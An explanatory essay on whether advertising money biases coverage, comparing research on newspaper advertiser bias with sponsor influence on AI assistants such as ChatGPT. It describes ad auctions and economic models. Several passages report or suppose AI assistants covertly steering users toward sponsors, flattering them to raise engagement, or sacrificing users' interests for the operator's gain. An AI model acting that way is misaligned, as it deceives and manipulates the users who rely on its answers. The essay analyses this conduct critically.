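# Whether advertising money buys favourable treatment, in the press and in AI assistants

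## How advertising pays for news and for AI assistants

Advertiser bias is coverage, or an answer, that favours a paying company more than it would have without the payment. Economists and media researchers have studied it for decades in newspapers, magazines and television. The same question now arises for AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions in ordinary language, because several carry ads. An assistant's operator is the company that runs it and sets its instructions. OpenAI operates ChatGPT and also built its underlying model. A hotel chain with a chatbot on its website operates that chatbot, even if it rents the model from another company. A sponsor is any company that pays the news outlet or the assistant's operator, whether for ads, for placement or as a commission.

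A newspaper may favour a sponsor by mentioning it more often or more warmly than its rivals, or by recommending its product in a buying guide. It may also leave out a recall or lawsuit that it would have reported about another company, and readers are unlikely to notice the omission. An assistant can do all of this in one reply. If a user asks for a cheap flight, it might list the sponsoring airline first, call it convenient and omit that a rival charges half as much.

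All these forms involve a comparison with something nobody sees, namely the article or answer as it would have been without the money. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, write the comparison for assistants as a formula:

effect = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the sponsor's product, u the user's preferences and c the situation, such as the question just asked. The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends x (or the user picks it) when someone has intervened on the sponsor's behalf, written do(π). The second is the same probability with no intervention. Suppose an assistant recommends a certain airline in 50 of 100 trials when its instructions favour that airline, and in 20 of 100 when they do not. The sponsored recommendation rate, the share of test trials in which the model recommends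 the sponsor's product, is 50%. The effect of the payment is 30 percentage points, because the assistant would have recommended the airline in 20% of trials anyway.

Researchers can test an AI assistant with and without ads, but they can't rerun a newspaper's past coverage without its ads. They have to rely on records of who advertised and what the paper printed. Reverse causation makes these records hard to interpret, because a company may choose to advertise where it already gets good coverage. Researchers can partly address this with fixed effects, a statistical method that removes stable differences between outlets or companies and so compares only changes within each pair. For example, they can test whether a paper wrote more about a carmaker in the months when that carmaker spent more with it. However, the launch of a new model could still increase both advertising and coverage in the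 same month.

Some commercial slant doesn't come from sponsors. An operator may promote its own products, and outsiders may rewrite their web pages so that assistants pick them up. Qiu and Mei distinguish both from paid advertising because self-promotion calls for antitrust enforcement, rewritten pages call for better platform security, and paid influence calls for disclosure.

### What a newspaper sells, and the wall

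Newspaper readers pay for the news, often less than it costs to produce, and advertisers pay to reach those readers. A print paper sells space by size and position, so a full page costs more than a quarter page and the back cover costs extra. Rates rise with circulation. Regular advertisers negotiate discounts on a year's worth of space, so they and the sales staff tend to know each other well. Online ads are usually sold by the impression, which is one showing of one ad to one visitor, and buyers quote a price per thousand impressions (CPM).

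Advertising long supplied most of American newspapers' revenue. The Pew Research Center estimates that in 2005 they took in about $49 billion from advertising and about $11 billion from circulation. Much of that advertising then moved to online platforms, and by 2020 newspapers' advertising revenue had fallen to about $9 billion, less than the roughly $11 billion they still earned from circulation.

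Newsrooms that depend on advertising have a rule against letting advertisers influence the news, which journalists call the wall, or the separation of church and state. Sales staff may not promise coverage or ask for changes to it. Editors choose and write stories without regard to who advertises, and the paper has to make its ads look different from its news, or label them. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells its members in its ethics code to "deny favored treatment to advertisers, donors or any other special interests". The code is voluntary, and a publisher usually oversees both the newsroom and ad sales. One of the best-known breaches came in 1999, when the *Los Angeles Times* devoted an entire issue of its Sunday magazine to a new arena, the Staples Center, and split the advertising profit with the arena. The journalists who produced the issue did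 not know about the deal. Native advertising, paid content made to look like the unpaid content around it, poses a different problem for the wall, because often only the label shows readers that a piece was paid for.

### ChatGPT's version of the wall

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put ads in ChatGPT. It published five principles with the announcement, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). One of them, called answer independence, reads in full: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you ..." OpenAI calls the unpaid part of the reply the organic answer. On its help page, OpenAI also says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" the responses.

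Only the first sentence rules out advertiser bias. A clearly labelled ad can appear below a slanted answer, which would make the third sentence true and the first false. The two main views on assistants disagree about whether to believe the first.

OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, charging $60 per thousand views with a minimum commitment of $200,000. It also reports that annualised revenue from the ads had passed $100 million by late March. On 31 August, OpenAI put the figure at $1 billion in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Annualised revenue projects the recent pace over a full year, so OpenAI had not yet collected that sum. Just over a billion people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so $1 billion a year is about a dollar per weekly user.

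By 21 October, ChatGPT ads were available in 89 countries according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, though The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the total as 83. OpenAI also counted more than 100,000 advertisers that had run a campaign since February. Some ad space is still unsold, and The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers can now also buy ChatGPT ads through two companies whose software places ads across many websites.

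### How an ad reaches a conversation

ChatGPT may show ads to adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription, and to people who use it without logging in. Subscribers to more expensive plans see none. When the ads launched, OpenAI let Free users turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages, as it explained in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It also kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics.

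The standard ad appears below the response and contains the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a line or two of text, an image and a link. OpenAI has since added other formats, and ads no longer appear only below the response. In September, *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. In October, *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a larger visual ad, shown while ChatGPT generates an image. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) described this format as advertising in the processing time between prompts.

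OpenAI's system chooses ads based first on the conversation. Advertisers supply context hints, which are plain descriptions of the conversations or topics where their product might be relevant, and the system weighs these together with the ad's text and the page it links to. According to OpenAI's advertiser guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*, the hints are not exact-match keywords and do not guarantee that the ad will appear. If the user has personalisation switched on, the system also uses past chats and earlier clicks on ads. The practice varies by country. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes an arrangement in which the system uses only the current question, a rough location and the type of device until the user has made a choice about personalised ads.

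EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises a more technical account that OpenAI gave in October. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads with similar embeddings. A language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and proposes candidates. Further checks remove ads that are ineligible, irrelevant or duplicated, or whose sponsors have spent their budgets. An auction then picks the winner and sets the price, and a final check can still block an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes the custom model as coordinating the whole sequence, including the auction, whereas EconoTimes says a separate tool decides placement and price. The two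 accounts would be consistent if the model calls that tool.

The ad system runs on separate services, models and code from those that write the answer, so a fault in it does not delay the reply. It still needs information about the conversation to choose matching ads, but answer independence is a promise that the ads do not influence the answer. However, another model writes a neutral introduction for each ad, so some of the AI-written text on the screen is there because a sponsor paid.

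### The auction

OpenAI sells the ad slot through what it calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a plain second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only just above the second-highest bid. In an example from The Keyword, a marketing news site, an advertiser who bids $5 beats one who bids $3.20 and pays $3.21. Because the winner's own bid does not set the price, advertisers have little reason to bid less than a click is worth to them.

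Because ads are weighted by relevance, a lower bid can beat a higher one. OpenAI's guide does not give the formula, so this example uses the usual one from search advertising, which multiplies each bid by a relevance score. Someone asks ChatGPT which tent will survive a wet week in Wales. Northfell, an invented tent maker, bids $3 per click and has a relevance score of 0.8. Bargain Barn, an invented discount store, bids $5 but scores 0.4, because its ad is mostly about garden furniture. Northfell wins, by 2.4 to 2.0.

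- Northfell: 3 × 0.8 = 2.4
- Bargain Barn: 5 × 0.4 = 2.0

Northfell wins with the lower bid. It pays $2.50 a click, the lowest bid that would have matched its rival's score (2.0 ÷ 0.8). Under plain second-price rules, Bargain Barn would have won and paid just over $3. If the relevance score estimates how likely a click is, the weighting also benefits OpenAI, because under per-click pricing an ad that nobody clicks earns nothing, however high the bid.

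A less relevant ad can still win the slot if its advertiser bids enough. If Bargain Barn raises its bid to $7, its score rises to 2.8, which beats Northfell's, and it pays 2.4 ÷ 0.4, or $6, per click. At the launch, OpenAI told users that when several advertisers competed, it would show the most relevant one first. In an auction like this one, that holds only when the bids are close enough. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports one vendor's finding that about one ad in seven was a poor match for the chat.

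OpenAI recommends that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. Many don't have to choose a figure, because OpenAI's software sets the bids under the *Maximize Results Bid Strategy*, the default for eligible new ad groups. By August most campaigns paid by the click or aimed at an outcome such as a purchase, so OpenAI earns more from them when users act on an ad than when they scroll past it.

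### Where the other assistants stand

The companies behind ChatGPT and several other AI assistants have made quite different commercial choices. The table uses company statements that Qiu and Mei compiled in May 2026, except for ChatGPT, where it uses OpenAI's pages up to October. AI Overviews are the summaries Google generates at the top of its search results.

| Assistant | Paid placement | What the company states |
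|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below answers, plus a visual format during image generation | Ads do not influence answers; the dearer plans have no ads |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, inside the overview | Ads come from existing search and shopping campaigns, through the usual auction |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the organic answer | An "ad voice" explains how the ad connects to the conversation |
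| Perplexity | No sponsored listings; product cards and in-app purchase | An algorithm ranks products; advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Meta AI | None disclosed inside the chat; a shopping mode | Meta may use conversations to target ads on its other apps |
| Claude | None | No sponsored links, no influence from advertisers, no unsolicited product placement |

Google comes closest to mixing ads with generated text, since its ads can appear within the generated overview. A chat with Meta's assistant may contain no ads, but Meta may still use it to help choose which ads the same person sees on Instagram. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented product that auctions places inside the generated text itself.

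### Four ways money can enter

The most visible form of advertising in an AI assistant is an ad shown beside the answer. The sponsor pays for a view or a click, the operator labels the ad, and the organic answer can stay unchanged. This arrangement can produce advertiser bias only if something links the ad system to the answer, so that the sponsor's interest affects what the answer says.

The operator of an AI assistant can earn commissions without showing ads, by taking a cut when a user buys something through the assistant, much as a newspaper does when a reader follows a link from a product review to a shop. When OpenAI introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on completed purchases and promised that the fee would not affect which products ChatGPT showed. Perplexity and Microsoft have also built checkouts. Because the operator earns money when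 a recommendation leads to a purchase, it has something to gain from steering recommendations even if nobody has bought advertising space.

An operator can also promote a sponsor through the system prompt, the instructions it gives a model before the user's first message, which the user does not usually see. One line is enough, such as "When someone asks about flights, mention this airline first." The line takes effect in every conversation at once, and the operator can delete it the next day. The resulting answer is a form of native advertising, with the paid part in the same voice as the rest. Qiu and Mei list several more elaborate versions that researchers have worked on, including auctions in which advertisers bid over the individual words of a reply and methods that write an ad-free answer first and then work the product into it.

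Advertising can influence an AI assistant most deeply through its training. An operator could train a model on examples that speak well of a sponsor, or reward it for replies that lead to clicks and purchases. In the second case, no one has to name a sponsor, because the model could learn by trial and error that favouring certain brands, or sounding enthusiastic about buying, brings the reward. The preference would then lie in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so an auditor would not find it by reading the system prompt. To detect the bias, the auditor would have to compare the model's answers with those of a version trained without the reward, which usually only the operator could supply.

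## The view that assistants will favour sponsors as the press has

Critics of advertising in AI assistants mostly expect that once ads bring in much of the income, ordinary business decisions will slowly tilt the answers, even if every ad is labelled and no operator orders its model to praise a sponsor. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on pricing and early safety policies at OpenAI, resigned in the week ChatGPT's ads began and explained why in a *New York Times* essay, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. Hitzig doesn't think ads are wrong in themselves, and she thought the first ones would probably follow OpenAI's principles. She worried that later ones wouldn't, because the business OpenAI is building creates "strong incentives to override its own rules".

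Her precedent is Facebook, which promised its early users control of their data and a vote on policy changes. It later dropped the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that some privacy changes marketed as giving users more control had made private information public. Other critics point to search engines. The security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author argue in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Google, which typically gets 80% to 90% of its revenue from advertising, now tunes its search engine more to its own needs than to its users'. Wu and Bao's *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) makes a similar comparison and adds that an assistant's answers vary from user to user and that it is unclear where they come from.

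These precedents support only part of the view. Facebook's case concerns privacy and voting, and Google's mostly concerns the ads and spam that crowd its results page. Neither shows a sponsor's money changing an unpaid result. Critics base that part of their argument on the many studies that find advertiser bias in the press, and on economic theory about why an outlet would please its advertisers when its readers want accurate news.

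### What a newspaper gains by softening a story

*What do the Papers Sell?* (Ellman and Germano, 2009) treats a newspaper as a business that serves both readers, who want accurate news, and advertisers, who want readers to be receptive to their ads. Some accurate reporting makes readers less receptive. A story about animal testing can put readers off the cosmetics ad on the next page, and years of such stories may change what they think of the industry. Rival advertisers often want the same stories left out, because a report on the dangers of smoking, for example, hurts every tobacco company.

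For a paper with no competitors, the model's profit formula comes down to this:

profit = pN + ραN(1 − tr)

N is the number of readers, p is the price each one pays, and r is the accuracy of the newspaper's reporting on a sensitive topic, from 0 (nothing informative) to 1 (full accuracy). The amount of advertising is α, and t measures how much accurate reporting lowers the value of an ad. The newspaper captures a share ρ of that value when it negotiates with advertisers.

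More accuracy pleases readers, so the newspaper can raise its price or sell more copies, but it also shrinks the term in brackets. Without advertising, the second half of the formula disappears and the newspaper reports everything accurately. With enough advertising, the second half outweighs the first, and the newspaper cuts accuracy to the lowest level that keeps the audience its advertisers want. Accuracy can fall suddenly, as in an example from Ellman and Germano's 2006 working paper, *What Do the Papers Sell?*, where it stays at 1 until α reaches 0.97 and then drops at once to 3/7. It reaches 3/8 when α is 4 and goes no lower, because below that level the keener readers would give up even a free newspaper.

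A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows what happens when one advertiser's share of revenue doubles. The Harbour Post takes in $10 million a year, including $1 million from Pellow's, a supermarket chain. A reporter discovers that Pellow's has been putting new dates on old meat. If the paper runs the story in full, it expects Pellow's to spend 30% less on ads, a loss of $300,000. If it softens the story, it expects 4% of its readers to find out and cancel. That would cost 4% of all revenue, or $400,000, because advertisers also pay less to reach fewer people. The paper therefore expects to lose $100,000 less by running the story in full.

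Now suppose Pellow's supplies $2 million of the $10 million.

| Pellow's share of revenue | Revenue if the paper runs the full story | Revenue if it softens the story |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9.7 million | $9.6 million |
| 20% | $9.4 million | $9.6 million |

Losing the readers still costs $400,000, but offending Pellow's now costs $600,000, so the paper gains $200,000 by softening the story. The two losses are equal when Pellow's supplies about 13% of revenue (4 ÷ 30).

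It also depends on how many readers find out. If only 2% notice and cancel, the paper loses $200,000 and should soften the story even when Pellow's supplies just 10% of its revenue. Ellman and Germano note that if readers could not detect bias, the model would predict the most extreme bias for any amount of advertising. They add that advertisers have more at stake than readers and so tend to watch the coverage more closely, which can give them more influence than their share of revenue suggests.

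### Advertisers who threaten to leave

Competition can reverse the result. If two papers want the same readers and neither can pay people to read it, a paper that is already free can attract more readers only by being more accurate. Advertising makes each reader more valuable, so the papers compete harder. In Ellman and Germano's model, once advertising is large enough, both papers end up free and fully accurate, although their advertisers would prefer less accurate reporting.

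Advertisers can undo this if they all publicly commit in advance to buy no space in any paper that reports on the topic above a certain level of accuracy. A paper that exceeds that level may win every reader, but it loses its ad income, which is worth more. Both papers therefore stay within the limit, and large advertisers can push accuracy down to the level a monopoly would choose. In the numerical example that level is again 3/8, and the papers reach it when α is only 1.54.

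Ellman and Germano cite real threats of this kind. Chrysler wrote to about a hundred newspapers and magazines that carried its advertising, requiring them to alert it in advance to content on sexual, political or social issues, or anything readers might find provocative. NBC lost its contracts with Coca-Cola in 1970 after broadcasting a documentary that criticised the company's working conditions in Florida. The network then stopped making documentaries on controversial domestic issues that involved an important advertiser.

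In the model, advertisers never have to carry out the threat, because the newspapers give way first. A lack of public quarrels between newspapers and advertisers is therefore weak evidence of either independence or advertiser bias, so researchers have to look at the coverage itself.

### When no advertiser asks

Germano and Meier (2013), in *Concentration and self-censorship in commercial media*, dispense with the threat. In their model, outlets suppress news that hurts advertisers' sales even though no advertiser complains or even follows the coverage. Germano and Meier's 2010 working paper derives this from three assumptions. Companies spend a fixed fraction of their sales on ads, they divide that money among outlets by audience size, and their sales fall as the public learns more about the sensitive topic. An outlet's advertising income is then:

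income = s × η × C(x)

Here s is the outlet's share of the audience, η is the fraction of sales that companies spend on ads, and C is the total sales of the advertised products. C falls as x, the amount of sensitive information that outlets report, rises. An outlet that reports more of this information takes audience from its rivals, which raises s, but it also reduces C and therefore every outlet's advertising income.

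A large outlet bears much of that loss itself. A small outlet among many bears little of it and keeps the readers it gains, so it has more reason to report. In the simplest version of the model, every outlet stays silent if there are fewer outlets than this:

(damage to sales × audience loyalty) ÷ value the audience puts on accuracy

For one set of values that Germano and Meier graph, all the outlets suppress the topic completely if there are five of them and report it in full if there are six. Real outlets are unlikely to switch so abruptly. The more general result is that the number of separate owners matters more than the number of titles, because an owner with ten titles takes into account the lost advertising at all of them. Outlets funded entirely by their audience show no bias in the model, though Germano and Meier acknowledge in the working paper that this follows "essentially by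 assumption".

The Harbour Post could lose the expected $300,000 because Pellow's cuts its ads to punish the paper, or because shoppers read the story and stay away, leaving Pellow's with less to spend. An editor who knows the accounts has the same reason to soften the story in both cases.

However, this theory is better at explaining silence about matters that hurt many advertisers at once than favouritism between rivals. If a story sends one advertiser's customers to another, the effects on ad income partly cancel out, and Germano and Meier find that self-censorship shrinks accordingly. Their model therefore gives more reason to expect an assistant to stay silent about the drawbacks of a whole type of product than to favour one sponsor's hotel over another's. To predict that favouritism, the critics also have to assume that the operator earns more when one particular sponsor gets the customer.

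### How a bias could arise in an assistant without an order

*Advertising Will Change AI*, a post by dfewer for the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, describes the advertiser as a second customer and "the one with the real money". It argues that an ad-funded operator keeps quality just high enough to stop users from leaving in large numbers, which is the Harbour Post's calculation on a larger scale. It also calls answer independence "a marketing pitch, not an obligation".

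ChatGPT's ad pricing fits Germano and Meier's assumptions quite well. A newspaper gains from an advertiser's sales only indirectly, through later ad budgets, whereas most ChatGPT campaigns tie OpenAI's income directly to clicks or purchases. Ad income per user is still modest, but critics expect the pressure to favour sponsors to grow. According to the Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*, costs are staggering, investors are impatient, and many users will probably never pay.

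Competition between assistants may not help accuracy as much as it does in Ellman and Germano's model with two newspapers. Their result changes if papers can attract readers with coupons or gifts, which amount to a price below zero. The papers then compete by spending their advertising revenue on gifts, and accuracy falls to nothing once advertising is large enough. An operator that attracts users with more free messages instead of more accurate answers would be competing in much the same way.

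In *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster*, Barcay (2025), who directs the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns for responsible technology, argues that an assistant could become biased without anyone deciding that it should. At a newspaper, somebody normally has to decide to soften a story. If developers reward a model for ad revenue during training, Barcay expects it to learn ways of influencing people that no engineer designed. In his example, a 22-year-old asks how to impress at a first job interview, and the assistant starts with clothes because fashion retailers bring in more ad revenue than career counsellors do. The advice is reasonable and names no brand, so a check for false claims or hidden product placement would find nothing.

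An assistant could come to favour sponsors without being trained on revenue. Suppose an operator tests two versions of a model on live users. Users rate the two equally, but one earns 3% more from ads, so the operator releases that one. It earns more because it is slightly less likely to tell people they could repair their old washing machine, but nobody on the team has noticed. After a dozen such choices, the assistant could favour sponsors considerably, and an investigator who searched the company's emails would find no instruction to do so.

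Operators could also select for engagement (how much and how often people use the product), since more use creates more chances to show ads. OpenAI's principles rule out optimising for engagement solely to earn more from ads. Hitzig points to reports that the company already optimises for daily users, probably by making the model more flattering. If so, engagement was influencing the model's answers before the company introduced ads, and advertising would add to that pressure.

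*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that even if an operator finds and corrects such a tilt, the conflict of interest remains, because the developer still benefits from engagement and makes its next decision under the same pressure. The paper applies the duty of loyalty that fiduciaries, such as trustees, owe to the people they act for. One of its remedies, which resembles a newspaper's wall, would separate the teams responsible for engagement targets from those that design training and evaluation.

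The argument also depends on models giving up some of the user's interest when the company has something to gain. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a majority of the models tested did so in many situations.

### Anthropic's reasons for refusing ads

In *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026), Anthropic explains why it keeps its assistant, Claude, free of ads. Its main example is a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would go through possible causes such as stress, surroundings and habits. An assistant with advertising would also have reason to consider whether the conversation offers a chance to sell something. The aims of helping and selling may often agree, but if ads influence the answers, the user can't tell which aim produced a given recommendation.

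Anthropic also objects to ads that stay separate from the answer, because they would reward the company for keeping people in the conversation when the most useful exchange might be a short one. It adds that advertising incentives "tend to expand over time" as companies build them into revenue targets and product plans. Anthropic also thinks an ad-based system could have unpredictable results, because developers don't yet understand well how the goals they set shape a model's behaviour. This reason is close to Barcay's, since a developer that can't predict how a goal will change a model can't promise that an advertising goal won't affect its answers.

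Anthropic accepts in the statement that more transparent ads, or ads that users choose to see, might avoid some of these problems, and that other companies might reasonably decide differently. It also says that it would explain its reasons if it had to revisit the policy. CIPPIC's objection to answer independence applies here too, because Anthropic remains free to change its policy.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it competes with OpenAI and refusing ads costs it relatively little. According to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, the company earned $16.3bn in the first half of 2026 from subscriptions and metered use of its models. Metered use gives Anthropic an incentive to increase usage, since it earns more when those customers use more. These interests don't make its reasons wrong, but the reasons are predictions from a company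 that has never sold ads, and its statement includes no measurements of how ads affect answers.

Refusing ads also has drawbacks for users. In *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of assistants funded by ads and subscriptions, a tighter cap on advertising's influence reduces the harm ads do to quality but also weakens the operator's reason to spend ad money on improving the service. The best cap for consumers can therefore lie somewhere between a ban and no limit. Hitzig has a similar worry about access, noting that the most expensive subscriptions to the leading assistants cost $200 to $250 a month. Even if advertiser bias is real, some users could accept it in exchange for a better free assistant.

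### What the argument depends on

The prediction that assistants will come to favour sponsors rests on five premises, and each could turn out to be false.

1. **Advertising money causes favourable coverage in the press.** If reverse causation explains most of the pattern, the main precedent is much weaker.
2. **A slanted answer earns the operator more than a neutral one.** If an ad below a neutral answer brings in just as many clicks and purchases, the operator has nothing to gain from slanting the answer.
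3. **Few users notice the slant, or few leave when they do.** The Harbour Post ran the full story as long as enough readers would have found out and cancelled.
4. **The operator's promises give way as advertising grows.** Independent audits or legal penalties could make a promise such as answer independence expensive to break.
5. **Revenue has some way of affecting the answer.** It could do so through the system prompt, through training, or through the choice between two versions of a model. Separate software for ads blocks none of these by itself, so the operator would also have to keep ad results away from the people and processes that shape the model.

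## The view that ads can be kept out of the answers

People who think ads can stay out of the answers can accept that newspapers have favoured their advertisers. They argue that the operator of an AI assistant would lose more than it gained by doing the same, and that software can separate ads from answers more strictly than a newspaper can separate ads from articles. The survey by Qiu and Mei showed that the main operators that carry ads have so far kept a visible boundary between ads and answers.

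### Trust as the product

In October 2025, three months before OpenAI announced ads, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with the economist Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, in the episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Cowen had used GPT-5 to find almost every hotel and restaurant on a trip through France and Spain, and it seemed wrong to him that OpenAI had earned nothing from it. Altman replied that users often named ChatGPT as the technology product they trusted most, even when it made more errors, because it was at least trying to give them the best answer. He said that taking money to rank a worse hotel above a better one would be "probably catastrophic for your relationship with ChatGPT". Cowen said he wasn't worried about payola (hidden payments for promotion).

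The argument is stronger for a general assistant than for a hotel website. Someone who catches ChatGPT selling a hotel recommendation may also stop trusting it with legal or medical questions, so OpenAI risks losing that user for the sake of one commission. Altman also said he was certain that hotel booking was not the best way for OpenAI to make money, and he did not expect ads to be its biggest source of revenue. In its August announcement, OpenAI describes advertising as one pillar of its business, alongside subscriptions, business products and metered use of its models. Customers who pay for those products could also leave if they stopped trusting the answers.

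Altman's alternative was a flat commission. ChatGPT would show its best guess at the best hotel and take the same cut whichever one the user booked, so no hotel could pay to move up the list. This removes the operator's reason to favour one hotel over another at the same price. If the cut is a percentage, though, the operator earns three times as much from a $300 room as from a $100 room, and nothing if the user stays with a friend.

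All of this assumes that users would find out. A traveller who enjoys the recommended hotel never learns that a better one nearby was left off the list. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* objects that users can't check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted the answers to favour a product, because they have no access to its training data or fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model). In a March update to its launch post, OpenAI reported that ads had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust. One would expect that result whether the answers were unbiased or had a bias too small to notice.

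Even if users don't notice the bias, others could expose it. An employee could leak an instruction to favour an airline, or a journalist could ask the same question a thousand times and publish the results. The threat to an operator's reputation is therefore a good reason to expect no secret deals with sponsors. It is a much weaker safeguard against a gradual bias towards sponsors that nobody ordered, because there would be no instruction to leak and no sudden change in the answers.

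### An ad the model never sees

A separate system can choose the ad after the chat model has written its answer. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT* reports that Asad Awan, an OpenAI executive, said the model has no information about whether an ad is present. The ad system reads the conversation, including the model's replies, but an ad chosen after the answer is complete can't change that answer. The probability that the assistant recommends the sponsor is then the same with and without the ad, so the effect in Qiu and Mei's formula is zero.

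The one deliberate exception is that a user can select "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, which shares the ad with the model so that the user can ask about it. OpenAI says on its help page that advertisers do not influence these replies either. It also says that later chats can refer back to the conversation if the user has allowed ChatGPT to draw on past chats. The ad's text could therefore reach the model again weeks later, but only for users who chose to share an ad.

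A bigger weakness is that the argument covers one conversation at a time, with a fixed model. The critics point out that ad results can still influence the choice of the next model. Suppose a product team finds that ads get 20% more clicks below answers that end with several options than below answers that end with one firm recommendation, so it makes ending with several options the standard style. The model still has no access to the ads, but its answers now leave users undecided just before they reach an ad.

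Altman gave a reason such a choice could be tempting. He told Cowen that ads on Google depend on "Google doing badly", because nobody would need to buy an ad above the best answer. Likewise, if ChatGPT's answer has already named the right tent and explained why, an ad below it for another tent is worth less.

OpenAI's response is a rule for its managers. Awan said the company ranks user trust first, followed by value to users, value to advertisers, and revenue. Under that ranking, the product team would have to reject the list of options if it made the answers worse. But outsiders can't see how the company applies the ranking, and a team may honestly believe that users like having options.

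OpenAI also says that switching to the ad-free version of the Free plan doesn't change how ChatGPT answers. Researchers could test this by asking both versions the same questions. A difference would suggest that the ad system was affecting the answers. Matching answers wouldn't rule out all influence from advertising, because if both versions use the same model, a style chosen to sell ads would appear in both.

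### Advertisers too small to threaten

Pellow's, the invented supermarket chain, could influence the Harbour Post because it supplied a fifth of the paper's revenue. ChatGPT's ad revenue comes from far more companies. When that revenue reached an annualised $1 billion in August, OpenAI reported tens of thousands of advertisers. If 20,000 advertisers spent equal amounts, each would spend $50,000 a year, or 0.005% of the total, and OpenAI would hardly notice if one left. So many advertisers would also find it hard to organise a joint boycott of the kind in Ellman and Germano's model.

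An auction weakens the threat further, because another bidder takes the slot. In the earlier example, Northfell won the tent auction with a score of 2.4 against Bargain Barn's 2.0. A third invented bidder, Fellside Camping, bids $3 and has a relevance score of 0.6, which gives it a score of 1.8. If the relevance scores are proportional to the chance of a click, the income from showing an ad is proportional to the price per click times the relevance score.

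| | Winner | Price per click | Price × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfell stays | Bidder with 2.4 (Northfell) | $2.50 | 2.0 |
| Northfell leaves | Bidder with 2.0 (Bargain Barn) | $4.50 | 1.8 |

Northfell's departure costs the operator 10% of its income from this slot. In general, the operator earns the second-highest score, or the third-highest if the winner leaves, so the more closely matched the bidders are, the less income it loses when one of them leaves.

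OpenAI is trying to attract more small advertisers. According to its announcement of the new tools, in September it linked its ad tools to Shopify, which many small online shops use. Awan has described a future in which a small business states its goals in plain language and AI runs the campaign.

However, having many advertisers overall doesn't guarantee many bidders for each question. If only Northfell and Bargain Barn sold tents and Northfell left, Bargain Barn would have no rival bidder and would pay only the operator's minimum price. Brands may also buy through the same few agency groups, each of which could move many brands' budgets at once. The first ChatGPT advertisers included clients of four global groups, Publicis, WPP, Omnicom and Dentsu, according to The Media Leader's *OpenAI’s ad model conundrum*.

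Advertisers can also have influence as a group without threatening anyone. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that agencies complained on LinkedIn in late August that ChatGPT ads weren't performing. OpenAI may want to fix that even if no single client matters to it, and it could do so by matching ads better or by giving answers that leave people readier to buy. The auction therefore protects fairly well against favouritism towards one sponsor, but it does little to stop answers from encouraging buying in general.

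### How advertising freed newspapers from political parties

Advertising has also made the press more independent. For much of the nineteenth century, most American newspapers openly belonged to a political party. The party gave them government printing contracts and early access to political news, and they supported its candidates. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006), in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, counted the daily papers in large cities and found that 11% called themselves independent in 1870 and 62% in 1920. The 1920 figure is 40% if papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic" are excluded. Advertising grew from about 50% of newspapers' income in 1880 to 64% in 1910.

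The tone of the news also changed. In the 1850s the word "slander" appeared in newspapers about one-twelfth as often as the neutral word "January", and by the 1920s about one-thirtieth as often. During the Crédit Mobilier bribery scandal of the early 1870s, many Republican papers left out early reports that hurt their party, and later printed them alongside attacks on the Democrats who made the charges. In the 1920s some Republican papers still suppressed stories about the Teapot Dome oil-lease scandal, but they no longer attacked the accusers, and most city residents could read the story in an independent paper.

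Gentzkow and colleagues explain the change with a model in which a newspaper decides whether to print a story that might hurt its party. It prints the story if:

C(a − c) + rθ > 0

C is the number of extra readers the story attracts, a is the advertising revenue per reader and c is the cost of printing a copy. θ is the political value of the story, which is negative if it hurts the party, and r is how much that value matters to the paper. Suppose a story attracts 20,000 extra readers, each copy costs 1 cent to print and each reader brings in 1.5 cents of advertising. The paper earns $100 by printing the story. If the party would withdraw $150 of support in response, the paper doesn't print it. If advertising rises to 2 cents per reader, the story earns $200 and the paper prints it.

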